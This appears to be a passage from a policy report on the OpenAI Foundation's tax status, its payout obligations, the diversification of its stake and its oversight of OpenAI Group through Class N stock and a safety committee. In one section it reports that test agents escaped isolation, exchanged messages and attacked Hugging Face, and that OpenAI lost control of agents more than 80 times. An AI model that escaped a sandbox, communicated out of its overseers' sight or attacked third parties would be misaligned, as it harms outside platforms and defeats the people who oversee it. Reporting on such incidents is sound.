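The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the Class N rights. An ordinary sale of common stock would probably not require notice, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors. The Foundation would have to give notice of a plan to sell Class N stock, or to weaken its rights so that the common stock would fetch a higher price. The attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review such a plan.

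Under the California agreement, the Foundation also has to hold its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. It could presumably exchange shares for other investments of equal value, since the proceeds would still belong to the charity. Giving shares to a government would be different, because the Foundation would have nothing to invest in their place. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake, but it has not clarified whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones. If the shares came from the Foundation, its exposure to OpenAI would fall.

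The attorneys general can also exert influence less formally. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet with their offices twice a year, and senior company executives must be available at least quarterly. Officials could use these meetings to ask for a diversification plan, much as Pennsylvania officials did with the Hershey trustees before the attempted sale of 2002. Delaware's office, which had Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, did not object in 2025 to a restructuring that left the nonprofit with nearly all its wealth in one company. This suggests that it did not consider the concentration an immediate breach of duty, but the decision does not commit it to accepting the same portfolio indefinitely.

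## If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation: what it would have to sell

If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, it would probably have to give up control of OpenAI before it had to sell any common stock. The ownership limit in section 4943 depends on votes for directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock appears to carry all of those votes. Its common stock, worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, would probably count as nonvoting stock, which a private foundation can usually keep.

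A simpler calculation compares the Foundation's 26 percent stake with the 20 percent limit. By that calculation, the Foundation would instead have to sell about $32 billion of common stock but could keep control. Under either calculation, the 5 percent payout rule would make it sell or give away roughly $8 billion of shares a year.

### How the Foundation could lose its status

Failing the public support test is the most predictable way the Foundation could become a private foundation. It would keep its public charity status for the year after it last passed, so it would have time to sell shares before section 4943 applied.

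Reclassification by the IRS would be more dangerous because it could reach back several years. If an auditor decided in 2029 that the shares the Foundation received in 2025 were a gift from one private source, the Foundation would have failed the test in both 2025 and 2026, and would have been a private foundation since the start of 2026. On the simpler calculation, it would owe about $9.7 billion in initial tax for 2026 to 2028, assuming the value of its shares did not change. It could ask the IRS to cancel the tax if it had reasonable cause and disposed of the excess. Howard Hughes's institute faced an audit of this kind in 1986, when the IRS was still examining its 1971 return.

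Congress could also extend the ownership limit to more charities, as it did in 2006 with donor-advised funds and some supporting organizations. Aprill's paper considers both whether the Foundation is a private foundation and whether it should be. But the complaints in Congress in 2026, which UCLA Law describes as part of a growing debate about oversight of tax-exempt organizations, were about the tax advantages of founders' gifts. Changing the tax treatment of future gifts would not limit what the Foundation already owns.

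### If votes follow the common stock

If every share of OpenAI common stock carried an equal vote for directors and the Foundation's disqualified persons owned none, the Foundation's 26 percent stake would be 6 percentage points over the limit. At the value in the 2025 tax return, each percentage point was worth about $5.4 billion, so the excess would be worth about $32.4 billion. The initial tax would be $3.2 billion for the first year. If the Foundation never sold the excess, the additional tax of 200 percent would be about $65 billion.

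Any shares that disqualified persons owned would increase the excess, while new share issues would reduce it:

| Assumption | Permitted holdings | Excess | Value of excess | First-year tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation has 26%, disqualified persons have none | 20% | 6% | $32.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Foundation has 26%, disqualified persons have 3% | 17% | 9% | $48.5 billion | $4.9 billion |
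| Foundation has 26%, Microsoft is a disqualified person with 27% | 0% | 26% | $140.2 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Foundation has 22.3% after the March 2026 funding round, disqualified persons have none | 20% | 2.3% | $19.6 billion | $2.0 billion |

The last row uses the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and the others use the 2025 return.

The Foundation could not use the higher 35 percent limit, because it appoints OpenAI's directors itself and no outsider has effective control.

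### Who the disqualified persons would be

All ten of the Foundation's directors would be disqualified persons. Not For Private Gain lists six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor's company builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and David Vélez and Robin Vince run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties could matter under the self-dealing rules but would not affect the ownership limit, which counts only ownership of the company. Sam Altman, the director most closely associated with OpenAI, owns no direct stake.

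Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, now leads the Foundation's grantmaking on AI resilience. Any OpenAI shares he owns would count if he were an officer or regularly exercised general authority over the Foundation's policy, but running one grant program might not meet that test. Greg Brockman is not a Foundation director, so his stake of just under 3 percent would count only if he qualified in another way, such as through past donations.

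Early donors could qualify fairly easily, because the 2 percent test excludes anything the charity received after the year of the gift. Elon Musk, its best-known early donor, would be an obvious candidate. But his status would affect the calculation only if he, his family or their companies owned OpenAI shares.

Microsoft matters most because its stake is so large. Buying shares in OpenAI's business did not make it a donor to the charity, but it could become a disqualified person indirectly. If OpenAI Group gave the Foundation enough cash to become a substantial contributor, anyone with more than 20 percent of OpenAI Group's voting power would also be a disqualified person. If voting power were proportional to common stock, Microsoft would qualify, and the Foundation's allowance would fall to zero. The Foundation therefore has a reason to avoid large donations from OpenAI Group, apart from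 their effect on the public support test.

### If votes mean the power to choose directors

The IRS regulation normally measures voting stock by its power to elect directors, so the Class N stock is decisive. According to Delaware News (2025), one of Delaware's conditions for accepting the restructuring was that the nonprofit keep the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them.

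Other shareholders can also remove some directors by a two-thirds vote. This power probably does not make their shares voting stock for tax purposes, because the Foundation still chooses the replacements.

One clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation suggests that Class B common stock might have some vote on directors. As the California Attorney General's agreement quotes it, the company needs the Foundation's approval to issue stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors," except for certain issues of Class B stock. The exception may just be a precaution, since the same agreement gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint directors.

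If Class B has no such vote, the Foundation has 100 percent of the voting stock, and all other shares, including Microsoft's, are nonvoting. Disqualified persons would have no votes, so the Foundation could keep 20 percent of the voting stock and the other 80 percent would be excess. Nine of the Foundation's directors sit on OpenAI Group's board. If they are the whole board, the Foundation could keep the right to elect only one director, because two of nine would be 22 percent.

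The tax would be hard to estimate because the 2025 return puts no separate value on the Class N stock. If an appraiser valued control at 5 percent of the company's value, or about $27 billion, the excess would be worth $21.6 billion and the first-year tax $2.2 billion. An appraiser might instead give the stock a very low value because it exists to protect a charitable mission and few buyers could use it to make money. Even the 200 percent tax would then be small. But the tax code has a separate penalty for willful, repeated violations that can take all of a foundation's net assets, so the Foundation could not safely ignore the limit.

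The reading based on directors is much stronger than the one based on common stock. The regulation's example uses the number of directors each class elects, regardless of what the shares are worth. Congress was also worried about foundations controlling companies, which Class N stock lets the Foundation do. The Foundation could still argue that Class N is a governance right rather than an ordinary shareholding, and the word "normally" gives the IRS some flexibility.

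The 2018 exception for Newman's Own would not help, because most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. That would be so even if holding Class N counted as holding all the voting stock, which the exception also requires.

### Giving up control and keeping the shares

Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation can sell its equity at any time and still control the board. Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code would encourage the opposite. It lets a private foundation keep nonvoting stock if its disqualified persons own no more than 20 percent of the votes, so the Foundation could give up most of its control and keep all its common stock.

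The Foundation would have to arrange the change carefully, because if it simply canceled its Class N stock, the common shareholders would presumably elect the directors, as they do at most companies. The Foundation's common stock would then carry votes, and at 26 or even 22.3 percent, its stake would still be over the limit.

The Foundation might not get five years to fix this. When nonvoting shares gain votes because a condition is met, the IRS treats them as acquired without a purchase only if neither the foundation nor its disqualified persons controlled whether the condition was met. That treatment normally brings a five-year grace period. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's own board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock.

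A safer plan would be to transfer the Class N stock to an independent public charity, which would appoint the directors. The common stock would remain nonvoting. The Foundation could not tell the new owner how to vote, because the IRS generally disregards a transfer with conditions like that. Alternatively, the Foundation could exchange some of its shares for nonvoting ones and let the common shareholders elect the board.

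Any of these plans could conflict with the state agreements. The Foundation would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice, and Delaware accepted the restructuring on the condition that the nonprofit kept control. The Foundation could therefore owe federal tax if it kept the Class N stock, or face a state lawsuit if it gave the stock up. California's wording is more flexible because it guarantees the Foundation's control only while the Foundation holds the stock.

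Waiting for OpenAI to issue more shares would not solve the problem. If votes were proportional to common stock, issuing another $122 billion of shares at the March 2026 price would reduce the Foundation's stake from 22.3 to about 19.5 percent. But the Foundation would still be over the limit if disqualified persons owned 1 percent, and its warrant could later increase its stake. If the Class N stock carries all the votes, issuing more common stock would not change the Foundation's share of them.

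### How long it would have to comply

Section 4943 gives a foundation five years to dispose of an excess caused by "a change in the holdings in a business enterprise" other than a purchase. When a public charity becomes a private foundation, its legal status changes but its holdings do not, so it is unclear whether the five years would apply. If the Foundation lost its status on 1 January 2029, there would be at least three possible deadlines:

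| How the period might run | Deadline | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days from the loss of status | 1 April 2029 | This is very little time to sell billions of dollars of shares or transfer control. |
| Five years from the recapitalization | 28 October 2030 | The nonprofit gave up profit rights for the shares, so the IRS might call the exchange a purchase. |
| Five years from the loss of status | 1 January 2034 | The Foundation's holdings did not change on that date. |

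The last date makes the most practical sense, since Congress wanted foundations to have time to sell shares they had not bought, but it has the least support in the wording of the law. The October 2030 date has some support from the rules for 1969 holdings, under which the time limit kept running while an organization was a public charity. With so much money at stake, the Foundation would probably ask the IRS for a ruling before it lost its public charity status.

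A second five years would be hard to get because the extension covers unusually large gifts or bequests of diverse or complex holdings. The Foundation has a stake in one company and probably did not receive it as a gift.

If Congress changed the law, it could set much more generous transition terms. In 2006 it gave donor-advised funds transition periods similar to those of 1969. If the Foundation had 100 percent of the votes when a similar law took effect, it could keep them all for 20 years. Its limit would then be 50 percent for another 15 years and 35 percent after that, as long as its disqualified persons had no votes. If votes were proportional to common stock, it could keep a 26 percent stake permanently.

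Selling before the change in status would also avoid a 1.39 percent tax on investment gains, which applies to private foundations but not public charities. On a $32.4 billion sale, the tax would be about $450 million if nearly all the proceeds were gain.

### Whether OpenAI Group is a functionally related business

The ownership limit does not apply to a functionally related business, whose activities themselves serve the charity's purpose. If OpenAI Group qualified, the Foundation could keep its control and all its shares.

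The best argument for this is that the company does the charity's main work. The company's mission is identical to the Foundation's, and its directors must consider only that mission when deciding safety and security issues. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety." The nonprofit was founded to do AI research, so the company arguably continues the same charitable work on a much larger scale.

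Critics reply that the mission is broader than building AI, which is only one way to pursue it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* cites the nonprofit's legal purpose: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches human abilities, benefits all of humanity. The letter also quotes Brockman as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

The company's commercial activities are an even bigger obstacle. Under tax law, it matters whether a business contributes importantly to the charitable purpose, apart from the money it raises, and whether it is larger than that purpose reasonably requires. Selling AI to businesses would not qualify just because it paid for safety research. The exclusion also covers a business that is part of a larger charitable operation, such as a museum's cafeteria, but OpenAI's business is far larger than the charity's other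 activities.

The Foundation would have a good case if it owned a separate safety laboratory, but a much weaker one for a company that sells products worldwide and whose other investors, who own about three-quarters of the common stock, expect a financial return.

### Whether the stake is a program-related investment

The Foundation could also argue that its stake is a program-related investment because it holds the stake mainly for a charitable purpose. Section 4943 does not count such investments as business holdings.

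In the nonprofit's favor, it controlled the business long before it received ordinary shares, and it still does. OpenAI's original plan of December 2024 weakens this point because, according to Not For Private Gain, it would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers. The nonprofit's board decided to keep control after discussions with the two states' attorneys general. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a May 2025 letter that the new shareholding would bring the nonprofit technological as well as financial benefits. The California agreement also entitles the nonprofit to use the company's research, AI models and staff when it reasonably needs them for its mission. An investment with a high return can still be a program-related investment if profit is not a significant purpose.

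Profit is clearly a significant purpose of holding the common stock, since OpenAI says the structure links the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value. The warrant is even harder to defend as charitable, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold.

The Foundation would do better to make this argument only for the Class N stock, whose main benefit is control rather than income. If the IRS agreed, section 4943 would not apply to that stock. The common stock would be nonvoting and therefore permitted, so the Foundation would not have to give up either class of stock.

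The IRS would have strong reasons to reject this argument. It could treat both classes as parts of one investment, because the Foundation received them together and the Class N stock helps protect the value of the common stock. It could also question whether stock that exists only to provide control is an investment. Accepting the argument would let a private foundation control a large commercial company by putting the votes in a separate class of stock, which would defeat much of the purpose of the 1969 law. The Foundation could reply that Congress deliberately exempted investments made for charitable purposes.

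### Whether the shares or warrant would be jeopardizing investments

Section 4944 would probably not require the Foundation to sell anything, even though nearly all its wealth is in one company. The section covers imprudent investments made by private foundations, and the Foundation was a public charity when it received its shares and warrant. Retroactive reclassification would not change this, because the Foundation passed the support test in 2024, which secured its public charity status for all of 2025, including the day of the recapitalization.

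Continuing to hold the shares would not be a new investment either. But the IRS could examine any new purchase of OpenAI shares, or a later change in the form or terms of the existing ones, such as an exchange for a different class of stock before a public offering. If the Foundation had to pay to convert its warrant into shares, that payment would count as a new investment, though it would be easy to defend if the shares were worth much more than they cost.

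If the recapitalization had come under section 4944, the IRS would have asked whether the board used ordinary care in giving up the nonprofit's profit rights for shares and a warrant. The board had independent advisers, and California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Not For Private Gain's assessment of the deal was incomplete because OpenAI had not disclosed the warrant's full terms.

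The IRS would also have considered whether the investments met the Foundation's financial needs. The deal looks weak on that point, because it left the Foundation, which had begun the year with only about $14 million, almost entirely dependent on shares that did not trade publicly. The IRS would have examined the warrant especially closely, because the regulation lists buying warrants as a practice that calls for close scrutiny. If the IRS had found that the Foundation gave up $26.8 billion of profit rights for an imprudent warrant, the initial tax would have been about $2.7 billion a year.

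### What the payout rule would require

Public charities don't have to meet the 5 percent payout rule, and the Foundation gives away far less than 5 percent. That share of its $167 billion would be $8.35 billion a year, but it awarded about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which Not For Private Gain calculates is less than 1 percent of its wealth. By December it had approved $1 billion of grants, according to IT之家.

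As a private foundation, the OpenAI Foundation would have to pay out more than twice as much each year as Lilly Endowment did in 2025. At that rate, it would use up its $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience in three years. It has also had little time to build a grantmaking staff, having made its first full-time hires only in March 2026.

Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* contrast the OpenAI Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. A payout rule would make the OpenAI Foundation's giving more predictable but would not make its board independent.

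The exact amount would depend on how the IRS valued the Foundation's assets. If the rule covered only the common stock, the payout would be $7 billion at the 2025 value and about $9.5 billion at the March 2026 valuation. The IRS leaves functionally related businesses and program-related investments out of the calculation, so if the Foundation successfully argued that its common stock was either one, it would also avoid most of the payout.

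A private foundation has until the end of the following year to make each year's payout, after which it owes a 30 percent tax on any shortfall. If the Foundation had to pay out $8.35 billion and paid only $1 billion, it would owe about $2.2 billion in tax.

Unless OpenAI paid large dividends, the Foundation would have to meet its required payout by selling common stock or giving shares directly to other charities. If it started with 26 percent of the company, met the whole payout with common stock, and the share price and the warrant's value stayed the same, its stake would be about 20.3 percent after four annual payouts and would fall below 20 percent, to about 19 percent, after the fifth. The Foundation would still appoint every director through its Class N stock.

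## How diversifying would change the OpenAI Foundation's oversight

The OpenAI Foundation could sell all its common stock and still appoint every director of OpenAI Group, because that power comes from its Class N stock. Selling would weaken the Foundation's financial reason to prefer fast growth to caution. But it would not make the Foundation's board more independent of the company, whose own board includes nine of the Foundation's 11 directors.

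Giving up the Class N stock would change oversight much more, because the Foundation could no longer replace company directors who ignored its safety concerns. Whether oversight got better or worse would depend mainly on who received the stock.

### Three possible outcomes

The Foundation oversees safety through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the agreements with California and Delaware, the committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security decisions.

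| | Sells common stock, keeps Class N | Keeps common stock, gives up Class N | Gives up both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation | The new Class N holder, or the common shareholders | The new Class N holder, or the common shareholders |
| Safety and Security Committee | Keeps its powers, and the Foundation can replace directors who resist it | Relies on a contract that is not public | Relies on the same contract, with no other tie to the company |
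| Money still tied to OpenAI, at end-2025 values | $26.8 billion (the warrant) | $167 billion | $26.8 billion, or nothing if the warrant goes too |

If the Foundation sold only common stock, the directors it appoints would be easier to remove. Other shareholders can remove a director with two-thirds of all votes. They held 74 percent of the shares in October 2025, so, assuming one vote per share, about 90 percent of their votes would have been needed. If the Foundation had owned no common stock, two-thirds of their votes would have been enough, and Microsoft alone could have supplied two-fifths of the votes needed. But the yearly limit on removals would still apply, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

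The Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. If the Foundation sold all its shares but kept the warrant, it would profit from OpenAI only after such a rise, so it might favor risks that an ordinary shareholder would avoid. To remove its financial interest in fast growth, the Foundation would also have to sell or renegotiate the warrant, if the terms allow that.

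If the Foundation gave up its Class N shares and kept the rest, its OpenAI wealth would all depend on a company it no longer controlled. The committee's approval right might survive because it comes from a contract. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it is still in place. If the company broke the contract, the Foundation could sue but could not replace the directors responsible.

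OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 would have had a similar result. The company would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain says this would have ended nearly all oversight of the company by the attorneys general, who regulate charities and can influence the company only through the nonprofit's powers. Under the final agreements, they can step in if the Foundation fails to remove company directors who undermine the mission, or if the committee fails to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

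An independent charity would therefore be a much better recipient for the Class N stock than the common shareholders. The attorneys general could supervise it as they now supervise the Foundation, and its directors would not need any connection to the company. Transferring the stock to such a charity could even improve oversight, if the charity had the expertise and information to use its power.

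Giving up both kinds of stock would turn the Foundation into an ordinary grantmaker. Nonprofit health insurers in California set a precedent when they became for-profit companies in the 1990s. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, they could convert only if their charitable assets remained permanently devoted to the public good. The conversions created the California Endowment and other foundations, each with a board separate from the company its money came from. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thinks OpenAI's restructuring abandoned that model.

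The model solves the problem of independence, but those foundations did not have to decide whether a company's products were safe to release. If the OpenAI Foundation gave up all its stock in OpenAI and no other charity took over the Class N stock, it could still pay for safety research, but no charity could choose the company's directors.

### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays many other times. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The reasons for the two formal requests are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented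 a serious mistake or asked for a few more days of testing.

Two months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents had also crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

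It is not known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. A veto over releases could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. The committee also has authority over model development, but to use that authority in time, it would have had to know about problems as they arose.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about the incidents. The claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case may not settle whether the Foundation met its oversight duties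 under the 2025 agreement. But it shows a financial risk of controlling the company, because the Foundation could owe penalties for the same events that reduce the value of its shares.

OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around late October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain when the committee had used its authority, what the company counts as a "safety and security" decision, and how the committee learns about incidents.

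### Independent directors and staff

The agreements required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. It met the deadline, announcing on 9 September 2026 that it had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the safety committee and became a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

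*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum. That is true of the numbers, but Christiano is not a safe choice for a board that wants to avoid criticism. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates a 15 percent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he says developers should slow down if necessary.

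Two independent directors can argue for caution but cannot impose it on the full board. If the board decides by simple majority, a proposal to replace the company's directors needs six votes, at least four of them from people who also sit on the company's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, were appointed to both boards.

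Selling the Foundation's shares would not remove directors' personal interests either. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who are on both boards, own equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

The committee may also lack the staff to check what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people for its grant programs but, as of September 2026, had no chief executive. The company must provide staff and resources free of charge under an agreement that is not public.

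The Foundation depends on the company for help in overseeing it, but could change this by selling a small amount of stock. Selling 0.1 percent of the Foundation's common stock at its end-2025 value would raise about $140 million, enough to employ 50 specialists at $1 million a year each for almost three years. These specialists would still need the access to the company's research and models that the California agreement already promises.

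### The case for selling

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, planned in early 2026 to push the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble burst, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If OpenAI's shares fell 80 percent from their end-2025 value, the Foundation's common stock would be worth about $28 billion, barely more than the $25 billion the Foundation has promised to spend on health and AI resilience. Selling about 18 percent of the stock at the end-2025 value would raise the full $25 billion. The Foundation would have to manage the proceeds carefully, because the income from them could cause it to lose its public-charity status.

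Selling could also make the Foundation's safety decisions more credible. The company's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues, yet the Foundation that oversees those decisions is one of the largest shareholders. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than the grants it approved in the eight months to December 2026. The directors may be able to disregard such a loss, but it would be smaller and easier to disregard if the Foundation had moved some of its money into other investments.

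A serious accident would make the problem worse. The Foundation would have the most reason to restrain the company, and to pay for repairing the damage, just when its OpenAI shares were losing value. Money invested elsewhere would be more likely to remain available.

### The case for holding

Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues that the company's success will pay for the Foundation's philanthropy. This is a reason to own some OpenAI stock, but it does not explain why the Foundation should keep nearly all its wealth there, since the stake will also be worth less if the company fails.

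A better argument is that the Foundation may need the most money in a future where OpenAI becomes enormously powerful. If AI eliminated many jobs or created new dangers, OpenAI's shares might be worth far more, and the Foundation could use the gains to help. The old profit caps served a similar purpose by reserving exceptional profits for the nonprofit. This supports keeping the warrant or a substantial minority of the shares. The argument is weaker if AI causes great harm and OpenAI loses value too.

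Selling could also reduce the Foundation's influence and investors' trust in it. Shareholders may object to a controller that can block a profitable product without losing any money. They could remove more of its directors or press it to weaken its Class N rights in return for new funding. Hershey's charter guards against a similar split between control and financial stake. The school trust's Class B shares lose their extra votes if its stake falls below 15 percent of the company. OpenAI's Class N stock has no known minimum-stake requirement.

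Aguilar and Bracy, two members of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, warn investors that the Foundation can sell its equity and keep control. The body that chooses the directors might therefore one day have no financial reason to care about the share price. The same freedom is an advantage for a charity that wants to protect both its money and its mission.

After selling shares, the OpenAI Foundation would have less money at stake in ordinary business decisions, and so less reason to watch for waste, bad acquisitions and excessive pay. This concern is weaker for safety decisions, where the charter already requires directors to disregard shareholders' profits. Selling gradually and keeping a meaningful stake would address most of the concern while still securing the money for grants.

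### Class N stock after a public offering

Under the published terms, the Foundation should keep its power to appoint directors if OpenAI goes public. Selling ordinary common shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Class N rights or create other stock that votes for directors, and either change would need the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring.

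But the Foundation could agree to weaken its own rights, and most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company seeking investors. They would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice, which is probably a better safeguard than the approval requirement. The committee's contractual rights are less certain, because outsiders can't check whether a public offering would affect them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and these contractual rights will survive.

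Aguilar and Bracy's coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share offerings, to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks and their possible cost to shareholders. Clear disclosure would help the Foundation as well as investors, because people who bought shares knowing that the Foundation could halt a release or sell its own stock would have less cause to complain if it did either.

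### Whether foundations make good owners

The Treasury complained that distracted directors harm charities. Klick and Sitkoff's study found that Hershey's share price jumped when the trust planned to sell, which suggests that foundation ownership can also harm companies.

That finding applies only partly to OpenAI. The share price might reveal waste that the Foundation tolerated, but it might also fall if the Foundation delayed a dangerous model, as its mission required. A study of shareholder returns therefore cannot distinguish good safety oversight from bad management.

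Supporters of foundation ownership can point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the maker of blockbuster diabetes and weight-loss drugs and uses its stake to fund scientific research. Such arrangements are more common in Europe, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Danish example shows that a foundation can control a very successful company and give away large sums. It doesn't show that foundation ownership caused the success, since the drugs might have sold just as well under another owner.

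The Danish foundation has an independent board, so its example supports separating OpenAI's two boards more than it supports keeping all the stock. The OpenAI Foundation could keep all its shares and still appoint more directors who have no role at the company.
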